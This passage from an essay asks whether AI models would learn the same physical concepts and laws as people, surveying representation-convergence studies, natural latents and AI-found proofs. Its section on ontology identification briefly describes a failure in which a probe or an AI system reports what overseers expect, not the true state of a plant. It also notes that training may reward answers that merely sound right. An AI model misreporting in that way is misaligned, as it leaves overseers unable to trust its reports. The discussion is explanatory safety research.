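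If a program produces many laws, people also need a way to tell them from mere correlations. In *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge* (October 2026), Mao and Zou reported a test based on compression. Their system, also symbolic, had searched public records of planets, spectra, crystals, earthquakes and other things, and had accepted 252 relations because they predicted new data well enough. For each relation, they calculated a compression ratio by dividing the length of the data encoded without the relation by the combined length of the relation and the data encoded with it.

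On this measure, a relation can predict well but compress the data only a little. The system records each value to a millionth of its typical spread, which takes about 22 bits. A relation that accounts for 90 per cent of the variation saves less than 2 of those bits, giving a compression ratio of only 1.06. A high ratio requires an almost exact relation.

Eight relations had ratios above 1.5. All were known laws or identities, and they contained only four distinct formulas. Of the 252 relations, 216 (86 per cent) did not compress the data at all. That percentage partly reflects repetition, since 170 of the entries used the same formula for a damped oscillation.

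The ratio is less good at identifying laws than the top of the list suggests. One of the eight relations says that two measurements of the same thing agree, and another gives the volume of a crystal's basic cell in terms of its dimensions. Both are nearly exact, but neither is a law of physics. The list also contains one real law seven times, once for each of seven planets:

v² = GM(2/r − 1/a),

where v is the planet's speed, r its distance from the Sun, M the Sun's mass and a half the length of its orbit. Its ratio is 4.62 for Mercury, 1.31 for Earth and 1.22 for Uranus. The Gutenberg–Richter relation, a statistical rule about how much rarer strong earthquakes are than weak ones, scores 1.24 and so comes out ahead of Uranus.

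Mao and Zou accept that their measure grades a relation relative to the precision of the data, so a real law recorded with noisy instruments would look like a mere correlation. To that extent, the grade depends on the observer. But better instruments should correct the grade, because more precise data widens the gap between exact and inexact relations.

### Models that have read Newton

Large language models are the most capable networks that people can talk to about physics, so it might seem natural to ask them how another kind of mind understands it. Vafa and colleagues tried something like this with three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the missing numbers. Most of the answers were poor. Much stronger models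 have since replaced these three, so the result is weak evidence about what language models can do now.

A perfect score would not have been much evidence about independent minds either, because language models learn from human writing, which often states Newton's law and uses human variables throughout. If a language model and a physicist agree about gravity, the model may have learned the physicist's view from that writing. The Americans and Germans in Planck's example likewise shared a kind of brain. Freeborn treats a model's understanding of language and its understanding of the world that language describes as separate questions, which need different evidence.

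Networks trained only on orbits are better evidence because their training data contains no textbooks. But researchers chose to record positions for them, and in Vafa's and Liu's orbit experiments they calculated those positions using Newton's laws. A network trained on such data could describe it in an unfamiliar way, but its results could not reveal errors in Newton's laws.

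## Do different AI systems represent the world alike, and can people read the result?

If separately built AI systems all arrived at the same representation of the world, that representation would probably owe more to the world than to any one system's design. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" are like two shadows of one object, so a network that learns from photographs and a network that learns from text might both recover something about the object. Huh and colleagues expected convergence because few representations suit many tasks at once, and because larger networks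 are better at finding good solutions and lean more strongly towards simple ones.

Matching up the internal variables of two networks one by one rarely works, because the networks may have different numbers of variables and arrange the same information differently. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treats as similar. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision network placed closest to it. They then listed the ten captions that a language model placed closest to that picture's caption, and counted the items on both lists. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for item i, and k is their length, the score is the average over all items of

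|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where the top line is the number of items the lists have in common. Identical lists give a score of 1, and chance alone gives 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

More capable language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

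### Neighbours without distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways for similarity scores to rise without any real agreement between networks. Some measures produce higher scores for networks with more internal variables, even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives networks with many layers more chances of a high score by luck.

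To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, repeat the comparison many times, and count only agreement above what the shuffled data produce. After this correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items mostly lost their upward trend. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure but stayed near 0.85 for the shared-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are.

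*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extended this beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each network using the set of links with the smallest total length, then checked whether the links were the same in two networks. The links generally matched better between more capable models. When the links also had to have similar lengths, the match was weaker and the trend flattened.

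Two systems can give different distances without contradicting each other about the world. If one thermometer showed degrees and another showed the cube of that number, their readings would mostly match on which days were alike but not on how much the days differed. Anyone who knew the rule could convert one scale into the other.

A more damaging result is that vision and language networks share far fewer nearest neighbours when the collection of pictures is larger. With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both networks because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the shared-neighbour score for its main pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision network could now match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matched its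 caption to one about the same model of car. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Longer captions helped only up to about 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text seem to form similar broad groups, such as cars, but to arrange the items within each group differently.

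Even the coarse agreement may come as much from people as from the world, because people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the apparent convergence may reflect spurious correlations. Gröger's shuffling rules out pure chance, but not a human habit that affects both the pictures and the captions.

### Molecules that no model had seen

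*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters and others as the coordinates of its atoms, yet their representations of small molecules partly agreed. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations closer to that of the best model.

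This held for materials like those in the training data, where the weaker models went wrong in different ways. The researchers then tested the models on larger and more complex molecules than most had trained on. Nearly all the models did badly, and their representations became more alike in overall arrangement because they left out much of the same information. So agreement between models doesn't reliably show that they are right. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports that five network designs trained on eight kinds of physical dynamics had similar trouble with unfamiliar conditions, and that neither larger models nor more complex data reliably fixed it.

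Shared training data explain much of the agreement on familiar materials. Two models of different designs trained on the same data were more alike than two models of the same design trained on different data. On the unfamiliar molecules, the models grouped by design rather than by training data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the effect of data directly by training networks on data sets that overlapped to different degrees, and found that more overlap made the networks more alike.

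Most of the materials models were also trained on energies that physicists had calculated with the same approximation to quantum theory, known as PBE. Like the networks that learned from simulated orbits, these models could agree perfectly and still share any error in the theory used to produce their data.

### Two telescopes, one galaxy

Telescope images avoid this difficulty because nobody calculates the light they record. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave images of the same galaxies from different telescopes to models mostly trained on everyday pictures. Larger models contained more readable information about a galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates its distance). Models with more of this information also agreed better about which galaxies were neighbours.

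In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) asked whether such agreement lets anyone carry a physical quantity from one telescope's images to another's. They studied 36 models and found better-than-chance agreement about neighbours in all 139 comparisons they analysed. They then fitted a linear probe to read redshift from one telescope's images and applied the same probe to the other telescope's images of the same galaxies. Within one telescope's images, the mean R² was about 0.5. Across telescopes, every R² was below 0, the score for guessing the average every time, and the median was −1.43.

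This is a harsh test, because the researchers did not allow the weights to adapt. Two maps can show the same towns in the same arrangement but with north pointing in different directions, so "go up the page" may lead to the right town on one and the wrong town on the other. New weights fitted for the second telescope gave useful readings again. But the neighbours may also have had little to do with the physics. Agreement about them hardly changed after Duraphe and colleagues removed the contributions of brightness, colour and redshift, so most of it must have come from something else in the images.

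### Hamiltonian or Lagrangian?

These models represent objects, but a physicist would also like to know whether separate networks learn the same laws. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built a network that has to produce something like a theory. It learns a function S of position x and velocity y for each physical system, and one rule, shared by all the systems, for calculating acceleration from S and its rates of change. The rule can combine any of 172 terms. The researchers trained many copies of the network that differed only in their random starting values.

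Two textbook theories fit this format. In simple cases, the Hamiltonian is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy and the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Take a mass on a spring, in units that make the mass and the stiffness 1. Its kinetic energy is ½y², its potential energy is ½x² and its acceleration is −x. The two theories calculate the acceleration as

−∂S/∂x, with S = ½y² + ½x², and

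(∂S/∂x) ÷ (∂²S/∂y²), with S = ½y² − ½x².

The Hamiltonian and Lagrangian descriptions both give −x for the spring's acceleration. Over 90 per cent of the copies trained only on the spring or the pendulum learned a Hamiltonian-type function. As the researchers added harder systems, most copies switched to the Lagrangian type. Fu and colleagues concluded that AI scientists agree, and that within their 172 terms only the Lagrangian description keeps working.

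Their choice of coordinates explains much of this. Hamilton's method gives the rate of change of momentum, which equals acceleration for a slow mass of 1 but not for a spring moving at close to the speed of light. In units where that speed is 1, the true acceleration is −x(1 − y²)^(3/2), where x is displacement and y is velocity. At six tenths of the speed of light, this is only about half of −x. The networks received velocities rather than momenta, so the Hamiltonian rule could not be accurate. Fu and colleagues concede this and say the switch is therefore not very surprising. But they report that the switch began with gravity, where momentum and velocity are still equal in their units, so the coordinates may not be the whole explanation.

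The evidence that the networks use Lagrangian mechanics is also uneven. For the fast spring, the Lagrangian matched the networks' calculations with an R² of 0.9999, but the Hamiltonian matched them almost as well, at 0.9995. The difference was clearer for a double pendulum, where the Lagrangian's R² was 0.97 and the Hamiltonian's was 0.73. The networks were also not very independent of each other, because they shared one design and one list of permitted terms.

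A network's function may express the same law as the textbook's even when the two functions differ. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) describes networks that predicted accelerations well using functions that did not match the standard Lagrangians but were apparently valid ones. For example, adding xy to the spring's Lagrangian changes the function but not the motion. If the notation reading is right, we should expect another mind to write the same law with a different function.

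### Concepts that must translate

The computer scientist John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis as a general reason for minds to share concepts. It holds that most details of one part of the world make no difference to distant parts, that a short summary captures the details that do, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use these summaries as concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one mind's concept must be translatable into another's, but they do not prove the hypothesis itself.

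A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a mind uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations and let Λ be a latent. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Under mediation, anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Under redundancy, either set of observations is enough to work out Λ:

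Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. Approximate redundancy means that someone who has seen either X₁ or X₂ has very little uncertainty left about Λ.

Suppose the temperature of a water bath is equally likely to be any whole number of degrees from 11 to 26. Alice has 200 thermometer readings, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is one degree. Let X₁ be the first hundred readings and X₂ the second hundred. The temperature mediates between X₁ and X₂ because the errors are independent. Either batch also practically determines the temperature, since the average of a hundred readings has a standard error of only a tenth of a degree and rounds to the wrong degree about once in 1.7 million tries. The temperature is not redundant over single readings, because a single reading rounds to the right degree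 only about 38 per cent of the time.

Suppose Bob has never heard of temperature. He might explain the readings by the average energy of the water molecules, or by a list of fifty quantities that includes the colour of the bath. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, and his latent mediates between the two batches, then it determines the temperature. His latent has to capture everything the batches have in common, and that includes the temperature because each batch reveals it. If these conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about the temperature given Bob's latent is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Here that is less than 0.0001 bits, compared with 4 bits for someone who has seen no readings.

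The conditions are also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose the first batch of readings as his latent, because it trivially mediates between the two batches. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's latent only if it can be determined from the first batch alone. Bob could also choose the second batch, so Alice's variable must be determinable from that batch alone too.

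In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent over well-separated chunks of the gas. Whether one chunk contains an odd or even number of molecules is not a natural latent, because observers can't infer it from the other chunks. The theorem therefore gives a principled reason why very different observers might use temperature and ignore whether the number of molecules is odd or even.

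### Where the guarantee runs out

A natural latent does not always exist. If one end of the cylinder is hot and the other cold, no single temperature is readable from every chunk. Chunks that touch also exchange molecules, so they share more than their temperature.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same observations and predict them equally well. A being with other senses might do neither. The theorem also requires Bob's latent to account for everything that links the two sets of observations, and a network that relies on many separate shortcuts may have no such latent.

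Differences in computing power can also give observers different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect a conserved quantity to be a natural latent between the earlier and later states of a system that scrambles everything else. For people, who cannot follow the molecules of an isolated gas, this suggests that the natural latent is the gas's total energy. But Laplace's demon can calculate the later microstate from the earlier one, so its natural latent is the whole microstate. The demon could still calculate the energy, but the energy doesn't give people enough information to work out the microstate.

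The theorem shows that a translation exists but does not guarantee that anyone can find it. If Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form along with the key, his latent would still determine the temperature, but someone who did not know his encryption method might never be able to read it. The theorem also covers only variables, so two minds that share every variable could still organise them into different laws.

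### Looking for our concepts in someone else's model

AI researchers use "ontology" to mean the set of things and properties with which a mind describes the world. The ontology identification problem is to find one of our concepts inside a model whose ontology may differ from ours.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant and uses thousands of unnamed internal variables to predict what the plant's gauges and cameras will show. To find out whether a tank is overheating, the engineers could train a second program, a translator, to work this out from the system's variables, using past cases in which they know the answer. But if the gauge worked in all those cases, two different translators would fit them equally well. One reports whether the tank is overheating, and the other reports what an engineer watching the gauge would conclude. Like green and grue, they differ only in cases nobody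 has examined. If the gauge sticks at 60 degrees while the tank heats up, the second translator will report that the tank is fine, even if the system's variables contain the true temperature. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem of this form in 2021, with a diamond in a vault instead of a tank.

This matters for checking what an AI system believes, if its beliefs are what its internal variables imply about the world. Asking the system is not enough, because training shaped its answers and may have rewarded those that sounded right to people. Reading the variables directly avoids this problem, but the readings have to stay accurate when conditions change. The redshift probes failed when images of the same galaxies came from another telescope.

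Some networks may be easier to translate than they look. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compared small networks that had learned many of the same features but spread them across their neurons differently. Comparing the networks neuron by neuron understated their agreement. In the two larger sizes, the measured agreement rose a good deal after a second network separated the features. These were toy networks, and people may not have words for the features that two networks share.

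### Proofs that people have understood

In some recent cases in mathematics, an AI system found something that people had not, and people then understood it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), by the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are. One of the problems is deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the number of steps in the best earlier methods grew roughly as n², and the new method lowers the exponent to 1.9992. In a note on the write-up that month, Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it.

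In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The startup's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof. Aaronson wrote that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the program Lean had checked the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

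These cases count against the idea that people can't understand what they couldn't have discovered themselves. Wolfram's dog, which recognizes only the words "sit" and "fetch", could not have simplified the philosophers' argument. But the cases are weak evidence about alien physics, because the models had learned mathematics from human writing and stated their results using human definitions, in a form meant for readers to check line by line. People understood the proofs without reading the models' internal variables, which may look nothing like the proofs.

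A network trained only on measurements would give predictions without any such text, and people would have to extract its law from those variables. The researchers who found Newton's force inside networks trained on orbits already knew the formula and used it to fit their probes. They could not have fitted probes this way to find a law that nobody knew.
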